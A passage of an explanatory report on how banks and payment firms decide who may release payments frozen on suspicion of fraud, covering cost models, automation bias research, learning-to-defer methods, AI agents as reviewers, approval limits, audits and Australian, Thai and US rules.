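Amarasinghe and colleagues instead measured how much of the possible revenue the retailer lost through wrong decisions. They assumed that missing a fraudulent payment costs three times its value, because it brings fees and attracts more fraud. They also assumed that wrongly declining a legitimate payment costs 0.8 times its value, and that correctly approving one brings in four times its value, including the customer's future purchases.

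For 100 payments of equal value, 15 of them fraudulent, the possible revenue is 85 × 4 = 340. Releasing everything loses 15 × 3 = 45, or 13% of that, and declining everything loses 85 × 0.8 = 68, or 20%. The analysts lost 8.9% when they saw the score, less than either automatic rule would have lost.

A bank might reach a different conclusion, because a missed fraud may cost it much more than a wrongful freeze. Let p be the share of held payments that are fraudulent, g the share of legitimate held payments that reviewers release and b the share of held frauds they release. With H and L as before, letting reviewers release payments is better than keeping everything frozen when

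(1 − p)gH > pbL, which rearranges to p < gH / (gH + bL).

If a reviewer guesses, g equals b, so with H = 50 and L = 1,000 the limit is the earlier threshold of 4.8%. The analysts who saw the score had g = 0.88 and b = 0.51, which raises the limit to about 8%.

If 5 of every 100 held payments are fraudulent, as in the Pix illustration, the analysts' mistakes cost 3,120, compared with 4,750 for keeping everything frozen. If 15 of 100 are fraudulent, their mistakes cost 8,160, compared with 4,250 for keeping everything frozen. Giving analysts the authority to release payments would therefore lower costs at the 5% fraud rate and raise them at the 15% rate. This assumes that the analysts' skill stays the same when the fraud rate changes, which may not be true.

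Better evidence can make a much larger difference. In the earlier invented example, 95% of genuine payments and 5% of frauds pass the check with the payee. If analysts release only payments that pass, the limit rises from 8% to about 49%. A bank should therefore improve the evidence analysts can obtain as well as their permissions. In the experiments, analysts worked from the payment's details and history, and contacting the customer was normally the senior colleague's job.

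*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) shows the same trade-off in a mathematical model of security alerts. In the model, software detects 98.4% of attacks, and analysts confirm 90% of the real attacks they review. When analysts can review every alert instead of about one in eight, the rate of false alarms that lead to action falls from 12.6% to 0.7%. But the share of attacks missed rises from 2.9% to 11.5%, because analysts dismiss some real attacks.

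The 90% figure is an assumption, and the retailer's analysts stopped only about half of the frauds they saw. PixSim's assumption that analysts refuse 55% of scams is close to that result. Its assumption that they refuse only 3% of legitimate payments looks optimistic, since the figure in the experiment was 12%.

### Automation bias and overrides

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. An analyst might leave the house buyer's payment frozen because the score is high, even though a note in the file confirms the solicitor's account details. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes. An analyst who has cleared 19 false alerts in a row might release the twentieth payment without checking it properly.

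*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews earlier research on why people rely on algorithms too much (automation bias) or too little. Time pressure and complex tasks can increase automation bias, while having to answer publicly for decisions can reduce it. People are more willing to use an algorithm if they have some control over its result.

Their own study provides evidence that people can recognise wrong scores in real work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, software gave them a risk score from 1 to 20. The researchers later learned that a technical fault had made some of the scores wrong, so they could compare the scores staff saw with the correct ones.

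If the software predicted a very high risk that a child would be removed from home, it marked the report for mandatory investigation, and a call worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Staff still chose not to investigate 34% of the marked reports. They overrode the system more often when it was wrong, choosing not to investigate 43% of the reports that were marked only because the score was wrong.

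Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. When they saw a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families in the first group and 15% in the second. This suggests the staff were often right.

A wrongful freeze is more like a score that is too high, and the evidence that reviewers correct such scores is weaker. Staff investigated 57% of the reports that the software had wrongly marked as mandatory. Some of these investigations may have been justified for other reasons, since the score was only one factor in the decision. Below the highest range of scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no similarly clear correction of scores that were too high.

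The study suggests several reasons why staff could correct the software. They had heard the original call and could look up the family's records themselves, so they had information that the score left out or got wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed. The study can't separate the effects of these conditions, and staff who have always worked with a score might not do as well.

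Requiring approval doesn't necessarily stop people from overriding a system, and this should hold for fraud review too. Fraud analysts should also be more likely to catch a mistake when they have information the model lacks. In the 2026 study *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, analysts doing police-type work to find crimes committed by the same offender often checked the AI's suggestions independently, by comparing them with a traditional analysis of the offender's behaviour.

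Fraud review differs from the hotline in other ways. The hotline's errors came from faulty data, which staff could notice by looking at the correct records. A false positive in a fraud system often comes from correct data about an honest but unusual payment, so analysts may not be able to spot the mistake in the records. They also face criminals who coach victims to give convincing answers. Allegheny County could learn from its investigations whether a report was serious, while a bank often never finds out whether a blocked payment was legitimate.

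The two experiments with fraud analysts can't show how strongly automation bias affects them. Neither included deliberately wrong scores, and most of the payments had mid-range scores, which gave little guidance. A better test would give analysts some legitimate payments with very high fraud scores and measure how many they release.

### Choosing which reviewer gets which case

Reviewers differ in skill, so a bank might reduce mistakes by choosing who handles each case. In a method called learning to defer, an algorithm estimates whether the model or a person is more likely to decide a case correctly and assigns the case accordingly. It can also choose among several reviewers. A simpler method, rejection learning, sends people the cases in which the model is uncertain, without considering how accurate the reviewers are.

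Learning to defer assumes that the chosen reviewer's decision is final. If the algorithm sends the house buyer's case to the best analyst, but that analyst can only recommend releasing the payment, the choice of analyst may make no difference to the customer.

Alves and colleagues created the FiFAR dataset to test such methods. It covers bank-account applications, not payments. It adds 50 simulated analysts to the model described earlier, which flags 5% of legitimate applications and catches 57.9% of frauds in validation. To produce each analyst's decision, the simulation starts with the correct answer and changes it with a probability that depends on the applicant's details and the analyst.

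The dataset also limits how many cases each analyst can handle. Without such limits, an algorithm could send every case to the best analyst, who could never finish the work. In some tests, half of the analysts are absent.

The model's weighted errors totalled 918 when it was used alone, with a missed fraud counted as 1 and a wrongful rejection weighted as before. The simplest method of adding human review automatically rejected the highest-scoring 5% of applications and distributed the next-highest at random among the analysts. Across tests with the full mix of analysts, it reduced the total to between 746 and 768. Two methods designed to predict each analyst's mistakes did worse, at 765 to 790, perhaps because the training data contained too few frauds.

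The type of analyst also mattered. When up to half of the applications could go to analysts in large batches, random assignment with standard analysts reduced the cost by 20%, to 731. With analysts strongly influenced by the model's score, the cost fell by only 11%, to 814. This illustrates how automation bias could reduce the benefit of human review. But the researchers chose how the simulated analysts behave, so the results can't show how real ones do. They warn that simulated experts can't replace real people, and that a bank would need data from its own reviewers to train such a system.

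*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a later method that is easier to train because it can use past cases that only one analyst reviewed, which is what most banks have. It estimates each analyst's chance of being right from these cases, then assigns a whole batch of new cases at once to minimise the expected cost of errors within each analyst's workload limit. In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, it reduced this cost by 8.4% on average. Training still requires the correct answer for each past case, which a bank often lacks for payments it blocked.

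FALCON, a method introduced by Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, counts the cases a person has already handled and takes expected fatigue into account before assigning another. A workload limit does not account for an analyst becoming less accurate over the day.

In one example curve, a reviewer starts at 90% accuracy, quickly warms up to 100%, and then declines towards 70%. In a session of 100 cases, this reviewer would peak after five and be halfway through the decline after about 38. The algorithm may therefore give a difficult case to the reviewer early in the session but let the model decide a similar one later.

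FALCON was more accurate than the methods Zhang and colleagues compared it with at every division of work they tested between people and the model. But the human fatigue was simulated, the cases were images such as photographs and tissue samples, and the method counted all errors equally. Before using it, a bank would have to measure how its own analysts' release decisions change during a shift. It would also have to consider the relative harm of releasing a fraudulent payment and keeping a legitimate one frozen.

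### AI agents as alert reviewers

An AI agent could gather evidence about an alert and then decide the case or recommend a decision to an analyst. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) proposes a system that combines a fraud model, explanations of its results and an agent that investigates cases. A policy then determines whether each case is resolved automatically or sent to a person. The system is a research design, so the paper doesn't show how well an agent releases payments at a working bank.

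If an agent may only recommend releasing a payment, the customer still depends on someone with the authority to release it. An analyst may also follow a well-written summary without checking the records, especially when the queue is long. The fraud experiments give some reason for caution, because explanations made analysts more confident without improving their decisions. But those explanations were short lists of facts, and a summary with new evidence might be more useful.

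An agent with the authority to release payments could do so within seconds, before a delay causes much harm. It could also repeat the same mistake across thousands of payments before anyone notices. An agent that sees only the data behind the risk score has little new evidence, and a coached victim could mislead it as easily as they could mislead an analyst.

A bank should judge an agent by the same measures as a human reviewer. The number of alerts it closes per hour measures only its speed. Agreement with past human decisions is also a poor test, because an agent that perfectly copied the retailer's analysts would also release about half of the frauds. In a better test, someone other than the vendor would count how many legitimate and fraudulent payments the agent releases from a set whose true outcomes are known.

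## Ways to design the authority to release

Even with good reviewers, a firm has to decide how much money a freeze covers, who may lift it, on what evidence and by when. The firm can make these choices only when no court or outside agency controls the release.

### Holding less money

A bank can limit the harm of a mistake by holding only the suspect amount instead of freezing the whole account. In The Star's *Thailand's Digital Economy and Society Ministry explains money trail suspension* (2025), the ministry explains that banks suspend only the amount that came from a suspicious account. Freezing a whole account requires a formal seizure order from the police. In the US, the consultancy Klaros read the Wells Fargo order as a reason for other banks to check whether a less restrictive measure than an account freeze would be enough.

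Holding only the suspect amount works badly when a criminal controls the account. Suppose a thief logs in to an account with £9,000 and tries to send £2,000. If the bank holds only that payment, the thief can send the other £7,000 somewhere else. The bank needs to block online access until it reaches the customer, but it can leave her physical card and existing standing orders working.

It also does little to restrain people who knowingly lend their accounts to criminals. Thairath, a Thai news outlet, reports draft criteria under which banks would suspend every transaction channel on all of a mule-account owner's accounts at every bank. This would stop a mule from switching to another bank. But if investigators wrongly identified an honest person as a mule, that person would have no working account, so a suspension should require much stronger evidence than a hold on one sum.

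When a bank has good reason to freeze a whole account, it can still release enough for rent, food or wages. Suppose a tenant has £4,000 in a frozen account. The bank pays £900 to the landlord she has paid every month for a year and lets her spend £100 a week. After six weeks, it has released £1,500 and £2,500 is still frozen. If there is a 20% chance that the money is stolen, the expected loss from the partial release is £300. The release is worthwhile if going without the £1,500 would do an honest tenant more than £375 of harm, since 80% of £375 is £300. Six weeks without money for rent or food would easily do more harm than that.

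A criminal can exploit partial release by naming an accomplice as their landlord. Paying only established payees prevents this, but it doesn't help a customer who opened the account last month. For a frozen business account, the bank could pay employees from the previous payroll at the same account numbers and check any new names separately.

### Limits by value and seniority

A firm can let analysts release small payments alone and require someone more senior for large ones. This keeps most customers out of the supervisor's queue and limits what a careless or bribed analyst can lose. A bank might set the following limits:

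- up to £1,000, any analyst can release the payment;
- from £1,000 to £25,000, a senior analyst can release it;
- above £25,000, a supervisor has to approve it after someone has checked the payee.

Criminals can get around a limit that applies only to single payments. If analysts may release up to £5,000, an £18,000 fraud can go through as four payments of £4,500. The software should apply the limit to the total a customer sends to the same payee over several days. It should also limit how much each analyst can release in a day. An analyst who makes 40 releases of £5,000 in a day releases £200,000, and a daily limit of £50,000 would cut that by three quarters.

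The limits also determine how many supervisors the bank needs. If 30% of 1,200 daily alerts exceed the analysts' limit and each takes a supervisor six minutes, the supervisors have 36 hours of work a day. Raising the limit so that only 10% exceed it reduces this to 12 hours. If a bank sets a low limit without hiring enough supervisors, customers will wait longer for their payments to be released.

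Customers making large payments, such as house buyers, wait longest under this design, and they are also the most likely to have a deadline. A bank can reduce the harm by having someone authorized to release large payments on duty whenever customers can send them.

### Two-person approval

Because either reviewer can refuse, two-person approval releases fewer frauds but also keeps more legitimate payments frozen. Suppose a bank holds 1,000 payments, 50 of them fraudulent. Releasing a fraud costs 1,000, and keeping a legitimate payment frozen costs 50. An analyst releases 97% of the legitimate payments and 45% of the frauds. These inputs are all illustrative, although the release rates match PixSim's assumptions for legitimate payments and scams.

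One analyst wrongly keeps 3% of 950 legitimate payments frozen, or 28.5, which costs 1,425. The analyst also releases 22.5 fraudulent payments, which costs 22,500 and brings the total to 23,925. If two reviewers must both approve each release and their mistakes are independent, they release 0.97 × 0.97 = 94.1% of the legitimate payments and 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.3% of the fraudulent ones. The total then falls to about 12,900.

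| Rule | Legitimate payments kept frozen | Frauds released | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 950 | 0 | 47,500 |
| Release everything | 0 | 50 | 50,000 |
| One analyst decides | 28.5 | 22.5 | about 23,900 |
| Two approvals, independent mistakes | 56.1 | 10.1 | about 12,900 |
| Two approvals, second reviewer copies the first half the time | 42.3 | 16.3 | about 18,400 |
| Two approvals, always the same mistakes | 28.5 | 22.5 | about 23,900 |
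| One analyst releases only if a check with the payee succeeds | 47.5 | 2.5 | about 4,900 |

These totals leave out labour and delay. The second reviewer checks the 944 payments that the first wants to release, and this saves about 11,000, or 11.6 per payment. If the extra work and waiting cost more than that per payment, the second approval isn't worthwhile. If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's decision half the time, the break-even cost drops to 5.8 per payment. If both always make the same mistakes, the second approval saves nothing.

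Fraud reviewers probably share many of their mistakes, since they read the same notes from a phone call with a coached victim. The last row uses the earlier invented example of a payee check that passes 95% of genuine payments and 5% of frauds. With those figures, one reviewer with evidence from outside the call does much better than two reviewers without it. A bank that wants a second approval could have the second person check the payee instead of rereading the file.

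The result also depends on how good the analysts are. In Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment, the retailer's analysts released 88% of legitimate payments and 51% of frauds when they saw the score. At those rates, letting one analyst decide would cost 31,200, and requiring two independent approvals would cost about 23,700.

A firm that doesn't bear the full cost of a wrongful hold may prefer to release nothing. Let H be what one wrongly kept payment costs the firm. Never releasing costs it 950H, and one analyst's decisions cost it 28.5H + 22,500. Never releasing is cheaper for the firm when

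950H < 28.5H + 22,500, which gives H < 24.4.

If the firm bears only 5 of the 50, never releasing a payment costs it 4,750, compared with about 10,400 for two approvals and about 22,600 for one analyst. Leaving everything frozen is cheapest for the firm, but the total cost, most of it to customers, is almost four times as high as with two independent approvals. A bank with capable analysts could therefore still save money by not letting them release anything.

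### Escalation deadlines and an emergency route

Under an escalation deadline, an undecided alert moves to someone with release authority after a fixed time. A default outcome, by contrast, settles what happens to the money. The deadline helps when an analyst has finished reviewing a payment but can't release it, or when nobody has opened the alert. The time should run from when the system freezes the payment, because the customer is already waiting then.

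Automatic escalation fails if the people who receive the alerts don't have enough time to review them. Suppose analysts handle 50 alerts an hour and 10% of them reach one supervisor, who needs 15 minutes for each. Five arrive every hour and the supervisor clears four. After an eight-hour day, eight are waiting and the next one will wait two hours, even though the bank has met every escalation deadline.

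An emergency route lets customers with urgent needs reach someone who can release the money. Bank of America's route in California was open only to customers whose hardship complaints reached its executives. In Thailand, anyone with a frozen account can phone the Anti-Online Scam Operation Center on 1441 and press 2. The target for unfreezing is three to four hours, according to Pattaya Mail's *Thailand fast-tracks relief for innocent citizens hit by frozen bank accounts*.

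A route open to everyone, such as a hotline, needs enough staff. According to Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* (2025), an average of 10,000 accounts a week were flagged as suspicious in September 2025, some of them legitimate. If one account holder in ten called and each case took half an hour, the hotline would need 500 hours of work a week, or about 13 full-time employees. It still wouldn't help people who don't know about it. The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025) reports plans for a system that would automatically find and unblock innocent people's accounts, even if the account holders haven't complained.

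Criminals can also claim an emergency, and so can coached victims, who sincerely believe they have one. In the comparison with one analyst, 28.5 of the refused payments are legitimate and 27.5 are frauds, so almost half of the customers who might appeal are fraud victims or criminals. If the emergency team releases only payments that pass the payee check, it frees 27 legitimate payments, which prevents 1,354 of harm, and 1.4 frauds, which cause 1,375 of harm, so the appeals roughly break even. But if a wrongful hold does 500 of harm instead of 50, because the rent is due or a house sale is about to fail, the same check prevents about 13,500 of harm. An emergency is a good reason to review a case sooner, and sometimes to accept more risk, but the team still needs new evidence.

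### Identity checks and the type of fraud

Releasing money after a successful identity check works well against account takeover, in which a criminal takes control of a customer's account and sends money without permission. The software can lift the freeze as soon as the customer passes, without an analyst. When Bank of America changed from a freeze to a block, for example, Californians could verify themselves with the bank instead of a state agency.

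The same check is useless against authorised push payment fraud because the victim is the account holder. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 held payments are fraudulent and that 90% of genuine customers pass the check.

- If all 50 frauds are account takeovers and 2% of the thieves pass, the bank releases one fraud and wrongly keeps 95 legitimate payments. The cost is 5,750.
- If all 50 are authorised push payment frauds, 90% of the victims pass too, and the bank releases 45 frauds. The cost is 49,750, which is more than if it had never released anything.

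Identity checks also reject honest customers who have no usable document or phone, as U.S. Bank's high rate of failed submissions showed. These customers need a branch or a staffed phone line where employees have the authority to lift the freeze once they are satisfied of the customer's identity.

The table shows how the designs suit the two types of fraud. These are judgements from how each fraud works, not results of trials.

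| Design | Account takeover | Authorised push payment fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Hold only the suspect amount | Poor, unless the bank also blocks the criminal's access | Good, though the victim may try another payment |
| Limits by value and seniority | Useful if the limits count split payments | Useful, because large scams get more attention |
| Two-person approval | Rarely needed after a sound identity check | Useful if the second person has other evidence |
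| Release after an identity check | Good | No use |
| Partial release for essentials | Useful after the bank has identified the customer | Seldom needed, because the rest of the account works |
| Escalation deadline | Good | Good, if the deadline doesn't force a release |
| Emergency route | Good, with an identity check | Risky without a check on the payee |
| Logging and audit | Useful | Useful, though some victims complain only months later |

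A bank has to know which type of fraud it suspects before it can choose a check. A payment from a new device just after a password change looks like an account takeover, so an identity check makes sense. The house buyer logged in from her usual phone, so proving her identity would add almost nothing. The bank needs to find out whether the account she is paying belongs to her solicitor.

Banks can guard against this by comparing the payee's name with the account details before the customer pays. Under the draft Australian rules described below, a bank would have to offer this check, warn the customer of a mismatch and let her stop the payment. The check would flag a payment to a criminal who poses as the solicitor but uses an account in another name. It would do little for a victim who has been told to expect the mismatch, or who knows she is paying a stranger but doesn't know the investment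 is fake.

### Recording and auditing both kinds of decision

A useful log records who released or refused each payment, when, why and on what evidence. Banks can buy software that keeps part of this record. In Autobooks' dashboard, each flagged payment has an audit trail and a note explaining what triggered the flag. The log is more important here because staff can release a payment with one click, and the instructions don't mention a second approval.

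An auditor then rechecks a sample of decisions. If the firm audits only releases, analysts learn that refusing is safe. In the earlier invented example, only one wrongful freeze in 20 came to light, which gave the analyst a private threshold of about 0.25%. If an audit exposed half of them, the analyst's expected harm from a wrongful freeze would rise from 0.25 to 2.5, compared with 100 for releasing a fraudulent payment, and the threshold would rise to 2.4%. The analyst would still be more cautious than the firm's 4.8% threshold requires, but much less so than before.

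Auditing refusals also takes little work because there are few of them. In the comparison, one analyst refuses 56 payments out of 1,000 and releases 944. An auditor who rechecks half of the refusals and 3% of the releases has 28 cases of each. The auditor should choose the cases at random and investigate them independently, because an auditor who only rereads the analyst's notes would repeat any mistake in them.

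An audit comes too late to help a customer whose payment has already failed, and a log won't deter a dishonest employee who expects to leave before anyone reads it. Writing long reasons also takes time that analysts could spend reviewing other frozen payments. For small payments, a short list of reasons to choose from, with room for a comment, may be enough.

### What overrides reveal about the model

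Bank model-risk guidance covers the harm that wrong or misused models can cause. For 15 years, the standard US text was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011 and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted in 2017. The copy published by the FDIC (2024) says that a bank should document overrides of a model, evaluate the reasons for them and track how they turn out. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve the results, are often a sign that the model needs revision.

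Suppose that when a payment is stopped for going to a new payee and the payee is a solicitor, analysts almost always release it, and customers seldom report fraud afterwards. The analysts are evidently using information that the model lacks, perhaps from a professional register. The bank could add the register to the model's data, and later house buyers' payments would not be stopped.

The override rate of a fraud control needs a more careful interpretation than SR 11-7 suggests. In the comparison, the analyst overrides the system in 94% of cases, yet reviewing the payments costs less than half as much as releasing them all, before counting labour and delay. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that a fraud model is faulty. A sudden rise, or a much higher rate for one rule or group of customers, is better evidence of a fault.

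A low override rate can also mislead, because if analysts can't release payments, the log may contain hardly any overrides even when the model is poor. A firm that restricts release authority should record what analysts recommend, including recommendations that a supervisor rejects. It still needs random releases or investigations to learn how often refusals are wrong.

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which doesn't mention overrides. It still recommends comparing a model's results with real outcomes, listening to the people who use the model, and considering changes when it performs worse than expected. Where a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, comparing its results with outcomes also helps test that judgement. A bank could monitor overrides for all of these purposes,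 but the guidance no longer recommends this.

The new guidance is also narrower. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes simple fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so it may not cover a rule that holds every transfer above $10,000, even if that rule freezes more legitimate payments than a model would. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies expect a bank's general risk management to cover. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI.

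Examiners will not criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, but they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. For fraud models, override monitoring is therefore best seen as a sound method from the 2011 text that banks may keep.

### Australia's conditions for disrupting suspected scams

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 comes closer to regulating the release. It requires banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms to act against suspected scams and protects them from being sued for doing so. The National Law Review explains that without this protection, a customer might complain that a bank broke its contract by holding a payment, and fear of such claims could discourage banks from acting.

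According to the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2025), the bank is protected only if it acts in good faith, complies with the framework and takes action that is reasonably proportionate to the suspected scam. If the bank finds that the activity isn't a scam, it must also promptly reverse its action where this is reasonably practicable. The protection lasts for at most 28 days after the bank receives the intelligence, but this doesn't limit how long a hold can last.

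Detailed duties appear in the Australian Treasury's *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—SPF Codes) Instrument 2026* (2026), which is still a draft. A bank that only suspects a scam would have to assess:

- how strong its information is;
- how likely and how severe the loss from a scam would be;
- how much harm its action would do if the activity turned out to be legitimate;
- how far it could practicably reverse the action.

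The first three factors correspond to the probability of fraud, L and H in the threshold formula. The draft counts harm to the customer, which a bank's own H can leave out. It also counts reversibility, which the formula omits, since a hold that the bank can lift in an hour does less harm than a rejected payment. The assessment wouldn't stop the bank from using automatic freezes, because the bank could still act at once if it had reasonable grounds to believe this was necessary to prevent loss.

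The draft requires a bank to reverse its action as soon as practicable once it identifies that the activity isn't a scam, and a bank that fails to do so could face a civil penalty. In its explanation of the draft, the Australian Treasury (2026) expects a bank that froze accounts during an investigation to give customers back control if it finds no scam. Under a separate clause, a bank that reasonably believes an account is being used for a scam would have to close, freeze or otherwise restrict it in proportion to the risk, considering the harm if the bank is wrong.

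The duties fall on the bank as a whole, so they don't require the analyst who reads the alert to have release authority. But withholding that authority could become legally risky. According to the Treasury, the bank's protection from lawsuits ends when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the activity is or isn't a scam. If an analyst establishes on Monday that the house buyer's payment is genuine and the supervisor releases it on Thursday, the buyer could argue that the bank had those grounds on Monday and wasn't protected for the next three days. The bank could answer that it had not reached a view until the supervisor agreed. No court has decided this, but a bank could avoid the argument by letting the analyst release the payment or by having the supervisor available the same day.

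The draft would require banks to record whether they concluded that an activity was a scam and the information behind that conclusion. Its list of required records doesn't include how long the customer's money was frozen or who had the authority to release it. The bank would have to let the customer reach a person within a reasonable time, but that person wouldn't have to be able to release the money. Complaints would also be slow, since the bank would have 30 days before it had to explain why one was unresolved.

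The framework is only partly in operation. A consultation on the drafts closed on 25 June 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026). Most duties start on 31 March 2027, according to the *Scams Prevention Framework* page from ASIC, Australia's financial regulator. New Zealand plans a safe harbour with similar conditions for online and telecoms providers, according to the New Zealand National Party's *New scam protections for consumers to kick off Fraud Awareness Week* (2025). One condition is that providers correct any disruption to legitimate customers as soon as they discover it.

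### Thailand's rules and how they compare

After the freezes of September 2025, Thailand announced a more specific target for release. Banks were also to notify customers by text message or in their banking app. The table compares these measures with the Australian drafts and the UK's four-day power.

| | Australia (Act and draft codes) | Thailand (September 2025 measures) | UK (four-day power) |
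|---|---|---|---|
| What the bank may restrain | Whatever is proportionate | The linked amount | A single outgoing payment |
| When a mistaken restraint must end | As soon as practicable | Within four hours to one working day | At once when the firm establishes that it should pay |
| Fixed limit if doubt remains | None on the hold, 28 days on the bank's immunity | None in the announced measures | End of the fourth business day |
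| Must the analyst have release authority? | No | No | No |

A target in hours is easier for a customer to enforce than Australia's "as soon as practicable", but it can be unrealistic if the evidence has to come from another bank or the police. Australia's wording allows more time for hard cases, but it also lets slow banks take longer than they need.

The Bank of Thailand followed these measures in December 2025 with guidelines on managing digital fraud, which it had released in draft that March. MLex's *Thai central bank seeks inputs on draft digital fraud management guidelines* (2025) reports that the draft required fraud monitoring, customer due diligence, a rapid response to fraud and information sharing. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Bank of Thailand Releases Draft Guidelines for Digital Fraud Management* (2025) adds that it covered support for customers affected by fraud and came with separate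 minimum measures against mule accounts. These headings show that the central bank wanted firms to manage fraud from prevention to resolution, but they don't establish who must be able to lift a hold, and the draft may have changed before December. The September targets are better evidence of how quickly Thai authorities expect banks to correct a mistake.

### Figures to track

A firm needs at least four figures to judge how well its release process performs. The third column gives their values from the illustrative comparison with one analyst, where available.

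| Figure | How to calculate it | One analyst | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release rate | Payments released ÷ payments held | 94% | Rises if staff release payments without checking |
| Time to release | From the automatic stop to the release | – | Leaves out payments that are still frozen |
| Fraud among releases | Released payments that prove fraudulent ÷ payments released | 2.4% | Is zero if the firm releases nothing |
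| Complaints upheld | Upheld complaints about holds ÷ payments held | – | Misses customers who never complain |

The release rate has to be read together with the fraud rate among released payments. With two independent approvals, the release rate falls from 94% to 90% and the fraud rate falls from 2.4% to 1.1%. A manager who saw only the release rate would think the process had got worse. Both figures should also be broken down by rule, payment size and customer group, since a good average can hide a rule that keeps stopping the same honest people.

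A bank should report the slowest 5% of release times and the age of every payment that is still frozen, as well as the average or median time to release. If it releases 90 payments after 20 minutes and 10 after three weeks, the median is 20 minutes, which doesn't reflect the three-week delays. Splitting the time into waiting for an analyst, examining the payment and waiting for someone with authority to release it would show whether the delay comes from staffing or from permissions.

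A bank needs months to measure how many of the payments it released were fraudulent, because victims may not realise at once that someone has deceived them. If it counts only the first week's complaints, it will overestimate how accurately its analysts decide which payments to release.

Upheld complaints identify individual failures but are a poor measure of how many there are. In Australia, the Act requires the operator of an external complaints scheme to report systemic issues to the regulators (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). A bank can look for these issues earlier by recording, for each complaint, whether an analyst had already recommended release and how long the customer then waited.
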